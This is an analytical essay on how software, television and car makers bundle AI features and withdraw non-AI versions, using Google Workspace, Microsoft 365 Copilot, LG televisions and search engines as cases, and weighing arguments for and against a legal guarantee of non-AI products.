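# Market pressure and the loss of products without AI

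## What it means to lose the option of buying without AI

Many makers of software, televisions and cars now sell only versions with artificial intelligence (AI) built in. A buyer who does not want the AI must accept it, search for an alternative that the seller barely mentions, or do without the product. One example is Google Workspace, the set of email, document and video-call programs that Google sells to businesses. The middle plan, Business Standard, costs $14 per person a month on an annual contract and includes Gemini, Google's AI system, which drafts messages, summarises files, generates images and takes notes in meetings. The cheaper and more expensive Business plans also include AI tools, and Google lists no discount for switching them off.

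Until January 2025, the firm could buy Workspace without Gemini, which was an add-on with its own price. A customer who took both paid $32 per person a month. When Google merged the two, it pointed out that this customer would now pay $14, "only $2 more" than Workspace alone had cost. A firm that had never wanted Gemini went from paying $12 to $14, a rise of about 17%, for something it had already declined to buy. Google does leave generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, out of some custom editions, but those editions carry restrictions on use, functions or both.

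### Four things a buyer may want to refuse

People who do not want AI in a product may object to having the feature, paying for it, giving it data, or being exposed to other people's use of it. Sellers usually respond to all of these objections by offering a switch in the settings, which can resolve one without resolving the others.

Workspace has separate switches for the Gemini app, meeting notes, what Google calls "smart features", and other AI functions. Turning off the Gemini app leaves the AI on in the other programs, so the firm's administrator has to go through the switches one by one. This can remove much of the AI that staff see, but the bill stays at $14. The feature-removal price, the difference in price between a product with AI and the same product without it, is therefore zero. The sums can be larger than $2. A columnist in the NZ Herald reported that the price of a family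 subscription to Microsoft 365, Workspace's main rival, rose 38% when Microsoft added its Copilot assistant.

Objecting to AI features is different from objecting to a company training its models on your work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, makes this distinction in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). Some people like AI features and others find them a nuisance, but people in either group may object to training. Google Workspace customers don't have to change a setting to refuse it, because Google promises not to train models on their content outside their own organisation without their permission. That promise covers only training, and software cannot summarise an email thread without processing it, so a lawyer who wants no AI system to process a client's letters still needs the feature to be off.

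Of the four, exposure to other people's use is the hardest to refuse. Google Meet, the video-call program in Workspace, can write a summary of a conversation in a document. In July 2026, Google (2026) announced that it would turn on automatic notes by default for meetings of three or more people on the Business Standard and Business Plus plans. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) gave 29 September as the starting date. Users can turn the notes off for meetings they host, but that setting does not apply to meetings other people host. In those meetings, participants see a notice before they join, and "eligible users" can stop the notes, according to Google's *New user controls for Take notes for me* (2026).

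Google has also designed a stricter setting that requires participants to agree before note-taking begins. It is off unless an administrator turns it on, and Google paused its rollout on 17 June to improve the feature, according to a notice in *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026). Google's *Take notes with me for in person meetings is now available* (2026) describes a version for in-person meetings, which began rolling out in August. A user presses a button on a phone or computer and later receives a summary and a complete transcript. A visitor at the meeting doesn't have a waiting screen or a setting to change.

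Refusing exposure also affects other people, because if one participant stops the notes, everyone in the meeting loses them. A law that let the visitor buy a Workspace plan without Gemini would not keep Gemini out of the meeting, because the visitor is not the customer.

### Bundles and defaults

A bundle is two or more things that a company sells together at one price. Economists call it "pure" when buyers cannot get the parts separately. The Workspace Business plans are close to a pure bundle, since Google sells none of them without AI and no longer sells the add-on.

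A default is what a buyer gets by doing nothing. A feature is opt-out if it is on until the user refuses it, and opt-in if it is off until the user accepts it. Google Meet's automatic notes are opt-out for customers on Business Standard and Business Plus and opt-in for customers on the Enterprise plans. Google's announcement gives no reason for the difference, but one guess is that large organisations have compliance staff who would object. An administrator may also set the default for the whole firm, sometimes by leaving the vendor's setting unchanged, and an employee who disagrees then has to find the matching setting and override it.

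People often confuse turning AI features on by default with including them in the price. *Microsoft and Google ram AI down your throat*, an opinion piece on the trade site ITdaily, described both companies as moving from opt-in to opt-out, and grouped Apple with them because Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, comes switched on. But Apple charges no subscription for Apple Intelligence, so an owner who turns it off has lost only a few minutes. A Workspace customer who turns off every AI feature still pays the higher price. *Opt in or opt out?* (2026), an item on the American public-radio show Here & Now, asked whether AI features should wait for the user's consent, using the example of an Instagram image-generation tool that Meta had by then paused. Making features opt-in would address that sort of complaint, but would not by itself lower anyone's bill.

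### How the option disappears

Buyers lose the option most directly when a seller withdraws the version without AI. Google (2025) stopped selling the Gemini add-on and adjusted its plan prices at the same time, and from then on the ordinary plan included AI.

A seller can also keep the option but hide it. In January 2025, Google's support staff told the developers at Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, that by default business accounts did not show the settings for turning off Gemini, and that administrators had to contact support to get them. The settings were almost useless to customers who could not see them. Google now publishes a list of them.

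Some software versions without AI stay in use but stop receiving updates. Microsoft ended routine free security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, apart from a temporary extension scheme, and its successor, Windows 11, comes with Copilot. The example is imperfect because Microsoft had also put Copilot on some Windows 10 machines. Still, a person who keeps old software to avoid new features takes on a growing security risk, even if the seller never forbids its use.

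Price can also take away the option of buying without AI. In a thread on Google's customer forum, *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU*, one customer with contractual reasons for keeping AI out of the company complained about having to spend large sums "just to get one feature - the ability to turn off a feature". This is a single customer's account, and it may be out of date, since Google now lists switches for Business plans.

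Finally, the law can prohibit the version without AI. In the European Union, a manufacturer may not sell a new car without automatic emergency braking, even if the buyer would prefer one. If a seller had only withdrawn, hidden or overpriced the older kind, a rival could in principle still offer it, but a legal ban applies to rivals too.

### What counts as "without AI"

Emergency braking also shows how loose the phrase "without AI" is. Many braking systems recognise pedestrians using machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out every rule. Translation programs and spam filters use it too. A product with no machine learning would be an unusual purchase in 2026, and hardly anyone who complains about AI wants to give up spam filters. Most complaints concern generative AI, such as offers to write an email, summaries at the top of documents, and unrequested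 pictures.

Sellers, too, are inconsistent about what they count as AI. Google's list of "AI features" in Workspace includes automatic translation of chat messages, translated captions and a tool that cleans up the sound in a call, as well as the tools that draft text. An employee who dislikes the drafting tools may depend on the captions to follow colleagues who speak another language. The list omits Gmail's spam filter, which also relies on machine learning. The custom editions leave out "generative AI features", but Google does not specify which items on its list that covers.

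From here on, a non-AI version means a product sold without a stated set of AI features, not one that lets the buyer switch them off. The set depends on the product. For office software, and for general questions about whether people want AI in what they buy, it is generative AI. For televisions it is mainly automatic content recognition, which is not generative but identifies what is on the screen by matching samples of picture or sound to a database. For cars it is the systems that detect obstacles or judge whether the driver is drowsy. Arguments about one set do not easily apply to another. For example, a car without emergency braking may hit someone who had no part in choosing it, whereas nobody is endangered by an email program that lacks a drafting tool.

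### Radical monopoly

The underlying worry predates AI products. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich called it "radical monopoly". If Coca-Cola has an ordinary monopoly on soft drinks, a thirsty person has lost a choice of brands but can still drink water. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product becomes the way to meet a need and shuts out what people could do for themselves. Illich's main example was the car. Once a city has spread out along its motorways, walking or cycling across it is no longer practical, and choosing a Ford over a Chevrolet doesn't change that.

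Illich described how families in Mexico had looked after their own dead, with a gravedigger and a priest as the only professionals. In the 1960s funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages of casket, church service and embalming. Within roughly a decade, legislators had started to make the undertaker's services compulsory. Mexico's new housing standards had a similar effect. The government meant them to protect buyers from bad builders, but they set minimums that a family building its own home in its spare time could not meet. Illich added that the self-built share of one-family homes in Massachusetts fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970, and blamed building codes, unions, mortgage rules and markets. The figures alone cannot establish those causes, because people who grow richer may prefer to pay a builder.

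By Illich's standard, an office suite that includes Gemini is an ordinary restriction, because the user can ignore the button and write the email themselves. AI meeting notes come closer to a radical monopoly, because one participant can't keep a conversation unrecorded if the others record it. If employers came to expect work at the pace of people who use AI, someone who refused to use it might lose their job even if a version without AI were still on sale, and Illich's argument would then apply in full.

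Illich's work only partly supports the case for laws protecting products without AI. He thought people needed protection from radical monopoly even where the majority was content with the product. Yet he dismissed consumer protection as a palliative, arguing that safer and better cars only deepened society's dependence on cars. He also held that intolerable monopoly cannot be defined in advance, which gives legislators little guidance. His remark that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them" is more useful. Each driver regards the harm from one car as negligible and drives. If that is right, high sales of a product with AI are weak evidence that its buyers welcome the change.

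In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner made a related argument that people have choices about technology but mostly sleepwalk past them. They judge a device by whether it works and what it costs, and find out later that it has changed their habits and their dealings with one another. Winner compared this to signing contracts "the terms of which are revealed only after the signing". He distinguished his view from determinism, the belief that technology drives society and leaves people no say.

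Winner thought the reply "you can always turn off your TV" was true only in a trivial sense. Turning off your own set doesn't stop colleagues from talking about television at work the next morning. His objection is too hard on switches in general, since a good one satisfies a person who merely dislikes seeing a feature. But it is fair when a switch is offered to someone who objects to AI in a meeting they were invited to. Illich and Winner both thought that people notice such social changes late, which is a reason to act before a technology is established. This also makes the argument hard to test, because nobody can yet measure the harm it predicts.

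### Four views

People who accept that the plain, non-AI version of a product is disappearing still disagree about what to do. Some want a guarantee, a legal duty on sellers to keep offering that version. Others would leave the decision to sellers, who stand to lose customers if they misjudge them. A third group would let companies bundle AI as they like but regulate how they sell it, for instance by requiring clear prices and consent before a charge goes up. For some products, especially cars, there is also a case for a mandate, a legal duty to build the technology into every unit, which deliberately eliminates the plain version. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If sellers drop the plain version because almost nobody wants it, a guarantee would make them maintain a product for very few people. If they drop it to raise prices or collect data, the market may not bring it back. It therefore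 matters how many buyers would choose the plain version at a given price, not just how many complain. People also disagree about whether a law can define what a non-AI version must leave out, and about how a guarantee would affect the adoption of useful AI and the safety of people other than the buyer.

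## The case for guaranteeing a version without AI

Many people want a right to refuse AI, but few ask for a guarantee in the strict sense. The nearest thing is a petition to the European Commission and other authorities that Erich Francois Hugo, who lives in Sweden, started in January 2026. The petition, openPetition's *Mandate AI Interoperability and Consumer Choice in the European Union* (2026), calls for users to be able to remove pre-installed AI completely "without losing device functionality". Hugo also wants rival AI services to get the same access to a phone's hardware as the pre-installed one, so part of the complaint is about whose AI people get. None of the demands concerns price. The petition had 337 signatures with more than four months left to run.

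Sheila Morovati, who runs the Los Angeles non-profit Habits of Waste, wants software companies "to provide no AI at all unless someone asks for it", according to pogueman's *Rise Up, People! Make AI Optional!*. Her campaign, Opt-In AI, seeks to change defaults rather than guarantee a separate version. In March 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development was drafting a right to service without AI, according to www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact* (2026). Companies would have to warn customers that a neural network was involved and let them switch to a human operator if they objected. This would help customers stuck with a chatbot, but it wouldn't help them find a word processor without AI.

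The arguments for a guarantee therefore come mostly from people who were arguing for something else. Four of them bear on it.

### Consent

Consent means little if refusing is impractical. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, said people need "meaningful ways to consent to the use of AI" in *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), King's College London's announcement of a survey Devlin co-wrote. Devlin said they should be able to choose when AI is applied and how it interacts with them, and to opt out "where it matters". In the survey, 70% of British adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

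*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists three conditions for valid consent, taken from medicine: the person must be informed, choose voluntarily, and have the capacity to decide. A firm that accepts Gemini because it cannot otherwise keep its email and documents has agreed, but its choice is only weakly voluntary.

Yet sellers set terms like this all the time. Someone who has to buy a car with a radio they didn't want has not had their consent violated, and if every component of a product needed separate permission, companies could hardly sell anything. Doctors need strict consent because they cut into people's bodies, whereas a buyer can ignore an AI button. Many people in the King's survey already limit their use of AI.

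Defenders of a guarantee can respond by narrowing their claim, as Devlin already does with "where it matters." Consent matters more when a feature reads a client's letters or records a conversation than when it sits unused in a menu. But the narrower claim mostly supports a reliable off switch, and supports a separate product only where buyers have good reason to distrust the switch. A customer who turns off Gemini and still pays $14 has a complaint about price, which consent does not explain well.

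A guarantee would also leave much of the consent problem unsolved. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent gap" that begins before anyone buys anything. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites without telling the people in them. A voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks cannot foresee everything a model might later say in that voice, and withdrawing permission does not remove the recordings' influence from a model already trained on them. Buying software without AI might keep a person's future letters out of such a system, but it would not affect photographs already collected.

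The ability to refuse AI can still be worth protecting for other people's sake. One writer, in a piece published by the National Education Policy Center in Colorado, wants to make "'no' a viable option" without banning AI entirely. The writer always declines face scans at American airports, partly to make refusing easier for others. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, encourages travellers to do the same.

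### The collective trap

A person can have good reason to use a product and still wish it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this among American college students who use TikTok and Instagram. If all of a student's friends are on TikTok, staying off it means missing their jokes and plans, so the student joins but might be happier if none of them had it.

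The economists define the trap by comparing two measures of a user's benefit. Let u(1, X) be what someone gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, u(0, X) what they get from staying out, and p the price. Set u(0, 0), the value of a world where nobody uses the product, at zero. The usual measure, u(1, X) − p − u(0, X), is the gain over staying out while others use the product. The second measure, u(1, X) − p, is the gain over a world without the product. A person is trapped when the first is positive and the second is negative. This can happen only if u(0, X) is below zero, which means that other people's use harms those who stay out. Economists usually assume that no such harm exists, which implies that people benefit from whatever they choose to buy.

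An earlier draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) describes how they measured both quantities. They first asked users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer drew an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it covered the sum they had asked for, so asking for more than they needed could only lose them an offer they would have accepted. The researchers then repeated the question, but told students that they would ask all the other participants at their university to quit as well. Finally, students chose between closing every participant's account, including their own, and leaving them all open. The researchers added money to one option or the other to measure how strongly each student felt. They promised to pay each of the other participants the sum that person had asked for, so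 closing the accounts would not lose them money.

The averages change sign between the first question and the last. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these figures for four weeks:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| A user leaves when the others are asked to leave too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
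| Everyone leaves together (users' answers) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves together (non-users' answers included) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The harm to a lone abstainer, as defined above, is the gap between the first and third rows, about $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. People who used a platform they wished did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as their reason. The researchers included navigation apps as a comparison and found no trap there. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them.

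The number of students who are trapped is less certain. In the choices involving money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. A month-long collective break may appeal to people who would miss the app if it vanished for good. In the 2023 draft, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and participants put the chance that the collective Instagram shutdown would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so disbelief probably did not produce the result. The sample also included only students, who may care more than older people about being left out.

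Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) later looked for similar pressure in AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. The average offer rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers also told roughly half the parents that, in a field experiment, pupils who had studied with unrestricted AI did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. Those parents came to believe that AI damaged quantitative skills, but they offered as much for the subscription as the others. However, more of them would have preferred that no student use AI (57%, against 44% of the other parents).

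In follow-up experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change how good they thought it was, or how many wanted a ban. Pressure to keep up therefore fits the results better than the idea that parents took AI's popularity as a sign of quality.

The finding applies to bundled AI only where other people's use makes abstaining worse. That is true of meeting notes and of tools that raise the amount of work a manager expects, but hardly of a colleague's drafting tool, which is more like a navigation app. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes another way individually sensible choices can leave everybody worse off. Each person gains from using generative AI, but models deteriorate as they train on one another's output. People who kept writing without AI would help slow this deterioration but would get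 no special reward for it, so merely offering a non-AI version might not persuade enough people to do so.

The trap argument is a problem for a guarantee, because a right to buy a different product does not stop other people from using the original. Every student in the experiment was already free to delete TikTok, and every parent was free to refuse the subscription, but they wanted everybody to stop. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues therefore suggest collective remedies, such as having schools adopt structured tools that help pupils work through a problem instead of giving them the answer. For social media, Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting features that make life worse for non-users, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account. Some of them have also founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media.

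A defender of the guarantee can reply that a group needs a product without AI to switch to. If a school's teachers and parents agree to do without generative AI, they still need a word processor, and if every word processor comes with AI, their agreement depends on settings that the seller controls. This is a good reason to guarantee a non-AI version to schools and other organisations that can decide together, but a weaker reason to guarantee one to each individual customer.

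### Exit as a signal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit lowers a firm's sales, and the threat of it makes complaints harder to ignore. Loyalty keeps some customers from leaving at once, which gives complaints time to work.

Bundling weakens exit because a customer who dislikes only the AI has to give up the whole product to register the objection. Sales figures don't distinguish someone who cancels Google Workspace because of Gemini from someone who cancels because of the price. Hirschman also saw that competition may not help when rival firms share a fault, because each firm's unhappy customers move to the other and neither loses enough business to notice. A company that leaves Workspace over Gemini and moves to Microsoft 365, which has Copilot,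 may not alert either firm to its objection.

Companies then start to treat usage figures as evidence of approval. When pogueman asked Google why people could not switch off AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, a spokesman replied that "people love our AI experiences" and were coming back to Search more. He added that Google offers a filter that shows only links, which people use for "a tiny fraction of searches". But the filter is in a menu labelled "More", and users can select it only after searching, when the AI summary has already appeared. Google's statements about usage may both be accurate, but they do not measure how many people would choose a search engine without AI if Google offered one just as prominently. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI*, similarly disputes the story that the AI boom has "been driven by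 consumer demand and organic user interest".

Selling a version without AI at a stated price would show how many customers think the AI is worth the extra money. If 30% of customers chose that version to save $2, Google would learn that the AI is worth less than $2 to them, which it cannot learn from counting clicks.

Sellers might answer that they can already see who opens the AI tools and who turns them off. Complaints also sometimes work even when customers don't leave. Before taking on AI, Morovati persuaded Uber, Grubhub, Postmates and DoorDash to stop including plastic cutlery in deliveries unless the customer asked for it. Her chances with AI are worse than that success suggests, because leaving out cutlery saves a restaurant money, while a software company that has raised its prices to include AI could lose revenue by offering a version without it.

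A more troubling objection comes from Hirschman's own argument that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and are also the ones who complain most effectively. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The lorries took the customers who would have complained the most, and the railway could fall back on public money. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed non-AI version might attract the people most likely to notice faulty summaries and careless handling of data, and leave everybody else with a worse AI product. The danger is smaller when the same company sells both versions, because it still wants to keep the critics as customers, but they would have less reason to complain about a product they no longer used.

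### Human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a much larger worry, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. At present, people influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that this dependence does more than deliberate choice to keep institutions serving human interests, and that we underrate it because we have never seen it disappear.

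Competition could drive products without AI off the market. If AI becomes better and cheaper than human labour, a firm that insists on human staff or close human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Less of the economy's income then goes to wages, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to please its citizens. The companies that gain can spend their money on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Something similar could happen in culture. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it would miss out on more, and eventually they may need AI to take part in some of it, much as people need lawyers to deal with the courts.

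A guarantee would protect consumer choice, one of the ways people deliberately exert influence. That influence is powerful for now because consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. But people can spend mainly because they earn. Suppose AI replaced so many workers that consumer spending fell to 20% of the economy. If all consumers spent the same amount, a boycott by a tenth of them would then withhold 2% of total demand instead of 7%. People would still have the right to choose, but they would have lost most of the spending power that gave companies a reason to respond to their choices.

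The guarantee also wrongly focuses on a company's products rather than its operations. Google could sell Workspace without Gemini and still use AI to write the code, set the prices and answer customers' questions. A firm that bought the version without AI for its staff would still have to compete with firms that used AI, and might not survive if they produced much more. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and a consumer right to software without AI is not such a plan.

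*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their forecast, along with another gradual scenario, and points out that such accounts commonly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while firms still needed people, workers would keep much of their bargaining power, and this argument for a guarantee would be weaker.

The best reply is that a guarantee could make it possible to reduce reliance on AI later. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over a task, which makes the takeover more likely. Continued demand for non-AI tools would give some people a reason to keep those skills. If a legislature later decided that schools, courts or hospitals had come to depend too heavily on AI, those institutions would then have other tools to buy and staff who knew how to use them. This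 would work only if enough people used the non-AI versions in the meantime, which a legal duty to offer them cannot ensure.

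## The case for letting sellers decide

Even people who dislike AI features can oppose a guarantee if they think a seller can judge better than a legislature which versions of a product are worth making, because a seller who judges badly loses customers. Several arguments support this view, each stronger for some products than for others.

### What a subscription buys

Microsoft has made the first argument in court. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission is suing the company over how it told Microsoft 365 subscribers about Copilot and a higher price. Microsoft's defence is that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model", according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of the case by the Australian law firm Maddocks. Unlike someone who buys a boxed program, which stays the same, a subscriber pays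 for a program that keeps changing and leaves the choice of changes to its maker.

Spell-checking shows why it is reasonable to let sellers decide. Early spell-checkers were separate programs that cost extra. When word processors began to include them, people who preferred a dictionary turned the checker off rather than getting a separate edition without it. If every subscriber could veto every addition, the maker would soon have to offer far too many versions, since ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations.

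But when Microsoft added Copilot, it raised annual fees in Australia by more than 40% for the Personal plan and almost 30% for the Family plan. Microsoft answers that, currency adjustments aside, these were the first increases since it introduced the plans there in about 2014 and 2013 respectively. Spread over ten years, a 40% rise is about 3.4% a year, which is unremarkable. Yet existing subscribers could keep the old price on Microsoft's Classic plan, which didn't include Copilot. If the increase had only made up for ten years of flat prices, the Classic plan should have gone up too. The subscription argument explains why Microsoft could add Copilot without asking each customer, but not why people who didn't want it should pay more.

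Subscribers who dislike the new price can cancel at the next renewal, which is a fair defense of sellers where leaving is easy. But people who bought a product outright have no subscription to cancel when its maker changes it remotely. LG's 2026 software update for its older televisions drops support for 360-degree virtual-reality video and may stop some picture-calibration tools from working, according to ChannelNews' *LG Begins webOS 26 Rollout For Older TVs*. Owners who install the update cannot go back to the previous version.

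### The cost of another version

A company that sells a program both with and without AI has to test each update on both versions, fix security holes in both, and train its support staff to recognise which one a caller has. These costs hardly depend on how many people buy the plain version. Only the sellers know the real figures, but suppose the plain version costs $5 million a year to maintain and the company has 10 million subscribers. That is 50 cents each if all of them share the cost, but $50 each if only the 1% who choose the plain version pay, and a version meant to save them money might end up more expensive than the one with AI. Guaranteeing a plain version would then either make the majority subsidise the minority or give the minority a right to something overpriced.

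However, sellers may already have done much of the work of making a version without AI. A program with an off switch for its AI features has to run properly when they are off. Google sells custom editions of Workspace without generative AI, and Microsoft put together the Classic plan. After users objected to its AI plans, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up work on a control that turns off every AI feature, as its chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, recounted in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026). Generative AI also uses computing time for every request, so a customer without it may be cheaper to serve. This saving could outweigh the cost of the extra version, although a customer who would never have used the AI saves the company very little.

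The sellers' better argument is that a promise to keep a plain version would limit the maker's freedom to rebuild the program around AI in later years, which a switch would not. If an email program's search box one day depends on a language model, the maker will have to keep the old search working for the plain version. Microsoft avoided this problem by making the Classic plan what it called a "static offering", which would get no further AI-related updates and would eventually end. A frozen version is cheap at first, but it still needs security fixes and slowly becomes outdated. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent guarantee than against one that lasts a few years after AI is added.

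### What rivals sell

If enough people want less AI, another company can make money by supplying it. This has happened in search. On 19 May 2026 Google announced an overhaul that puts AI answers at the top of the page, with no way to turn them off, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). Its rival DuckDuckGo offers a search page at a separate address that switches off all AI features and filters out as much AI-generated content as it can. By 28 May, visits to that page had tripled from their usual level, and had run about 84% above normal since Google's announcement, according to figures in *DuckDuckGo sees massive traffic surge for 'No AI' search option* (Shah, 2026). Installs of DuckDuckGo's app rose by almost a third, according to *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* (PC Gamer, 2026). Google itself suggested DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted search without AI, according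 to *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026).

Some people even pay for a search engine that does not place AI answers above its results. Kagi, which also has no advertisements, charges $5 to $10 a month. It had 72,847 subscribers in July 2026, up from 38,000 in February 2025, according to CBINEWS's *AI的"杀手级功能"？或许就是没有AI* (2026), a column on a Chinese trade site. At those prices, subscribers pay between $4.4 million and $8.7 million a year, which may be enough for a small company. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's own count of more than 2 billion people who see its AI Overviews, which is more than 27,000 for every Kagi subscriber. DuckDuckGo's figures are growth rates, and a number that has tripled could still be small.

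Other companies make AI optional or limit its access to user data instead of leaving it out. Obsidian, a note-taking program, has AI only if the user adds a plug-in, according to Singh. Proton, which sells private email, gives its AI chatbot no access to a user's messages by default, so anyone who wants help with an email has to paste it in. Firefox has a switch that turns off all its AI, although only about 1% of users use it.

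Basic phones are on sale too. AFP's *Dumbphones offer Gen Z solution to 'AI fatigue'* (2026) featured Charlie Capp, a 23-year-old who chose a flip phone. But someone who buys a flip phone usually gives up a large screen and most apps along with the AI, so this is weak evidence of demand for an ordinary smartphone without AI. The Straits Times' *The hottest Gen Z tech trend?* (2026) described people who build "cyberdecks", home-made computers meant as an explicit rejection of AI, from spare parts and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer sold as a bare circuit board). They may do this because they enjoy building things or because nobody sells what they want.

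Search engines have rivals because people can switch in seconds without anyone else's agreement. An office suite is harder to leave because colleagues and clients send files in its formats, and the employer often chooses it. A new rival would have to match hundreds of functions before it could attract customers by leaving out AI. Many users of such software are captive buyers, people who dislike a change but buy the product anyway because switching would be worse. Rivals also can't help someone who objects to AI notes in other people's meetings.

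Defenders of the market can argue that the lack of a rival without AI may only mean there are too few customers to support one. Search offers some evidence for this, because leaving Google is easy and most people have stayed, though habit must explain part of that. The lack of a large rival office suite without AI is much weaker evidence, since people who want one might still be unable to switch.

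### When sellers back down

Customers who cannot easily switch products can still complain. In December 2025, owners of some LG televisions found that a software update had added a Copilot icon they could not delete. After complaints on social media, LG promised to let them remove it, according to Çıtak's *LG backs down on Copilot shortcut after TV users push back* (2025). LG confirmed the change on 19 December but gave no timeline, according to MobileSyrup's *LG walks back unremovable Microsoft Copilot on TVs* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *LG responds swiftly to user backlash* reported LG's explanation that the icon only opened Microsoft's website in the television's browser, and that the microphone stayed off unless the user allowed it.

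No law forced LG to respond, so its response is some evidence that the market works. But the owners had already paid for their televisions, and LG risked only its reputation and some future sales. The concession was also small. LG answered the complaints with a promise about the icon, but it still planned to build Copilot more deeply into its television software, according to the Ars Technica article *LG TVs’ unremovable Copilot shortcut*.

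Mozilla gave its users more by adding an off switch for AI in Firefox. Enzor-DeMeo had talked about bringing AI into the browser in interviews before his appointment was announced. He hurried the off switch partly because of the backlash and partly because he too was tired of seeing AI "pop up everywhere". Complaints from Firefox users have more force than complaints from television owners, because a Firefox user can install another browser in a few minutes.

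Microsoft's reversal in Australia owed more to a regulator than to the threat of cancellations. After the ACCC took it to court, the company emailed subscribers offering them a switch to the Classic plan and a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Subscribers had been able to cancel all along, but Microsoft had not made them the same offer before the court action.

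### Learning by use

People cannot always tell whether they want a feature until they have tried it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) notes that earlier research on technology supports the view that experience typically increases acceptance. If that holds for AI, some buyers who choose a version without it would have liked it, and including AI by default would correct their mistake.

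A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at North Carolina's transport department partly supports this argument. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed 124 employees before and after eight weeks of use. Of the 35 who began as sceptics, 14 moved to a more favourable group. They might never have opened Copilot if they had had to ask for it. However, 13 of the 19 most enthusiastic employees became less enthusiastic, and the average score for usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5. Employees' intention to use Copilot barely changed.

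Some of this movement is probably due to chance. People who give unusually high or low answers in one survey tend to give answers closer to the average in the next, and the study had no comparison group without Copilot. The employees also received weekly training, which a seller who only adds a button does not provide.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did use comparison groups. They had 1,065 American users of Google Search install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left search unchanged for one group, removed the AI summaries for a second, and sent a third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. People with and without the summaries were equally satisfied with search, rating it about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

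When a summary appeared, it cut clicks to outside websites by about 38%. People evidently relied on the summaries but did not find search any better with them. The two groups also ended with the same level of trust in AI, so another two weeks of exposure had not increased it. Google had been showing AI summaries since 2024, though, and participants may have made up their minds before the experiment began. A seller could also take some comfort from the result, because a feature is unlikely to have bothered people who don't notice when it disappears.

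AI Mode was less popular. More of its users dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who stayed rated search at about 3 out of 5, and the true average was probably lower because the unhappiest users were the most likely to have left. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live events. Those who had only a chat interface took longer, were less satisfied, and put a lower value on the event they chose. Including AI by default therefore seems fairly harmless when it appears beside the old way of doing something, but more harmful when it replaces the old way.

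People who buy AI separately often cancel it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026, and providers kept only 20% to 45% of their customers from one year to the next. Many of those who left may have switched to a rival rather than given up on AI. Either way, customers are comparing products and cancelling the ones they no longer want, which they cannot do with one part of a bundle.

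Sellers can fairly object that an optional trial mostly attracts people who are already curious and misses sceptics like the 14 in North Carolina. But a company could reach the sceptics by including AI free for three months and then asking each customer whether to keep it at a stated price. The learning argument justifies a trial, but not charging people for AI after they have tried it and decided they don't want it.

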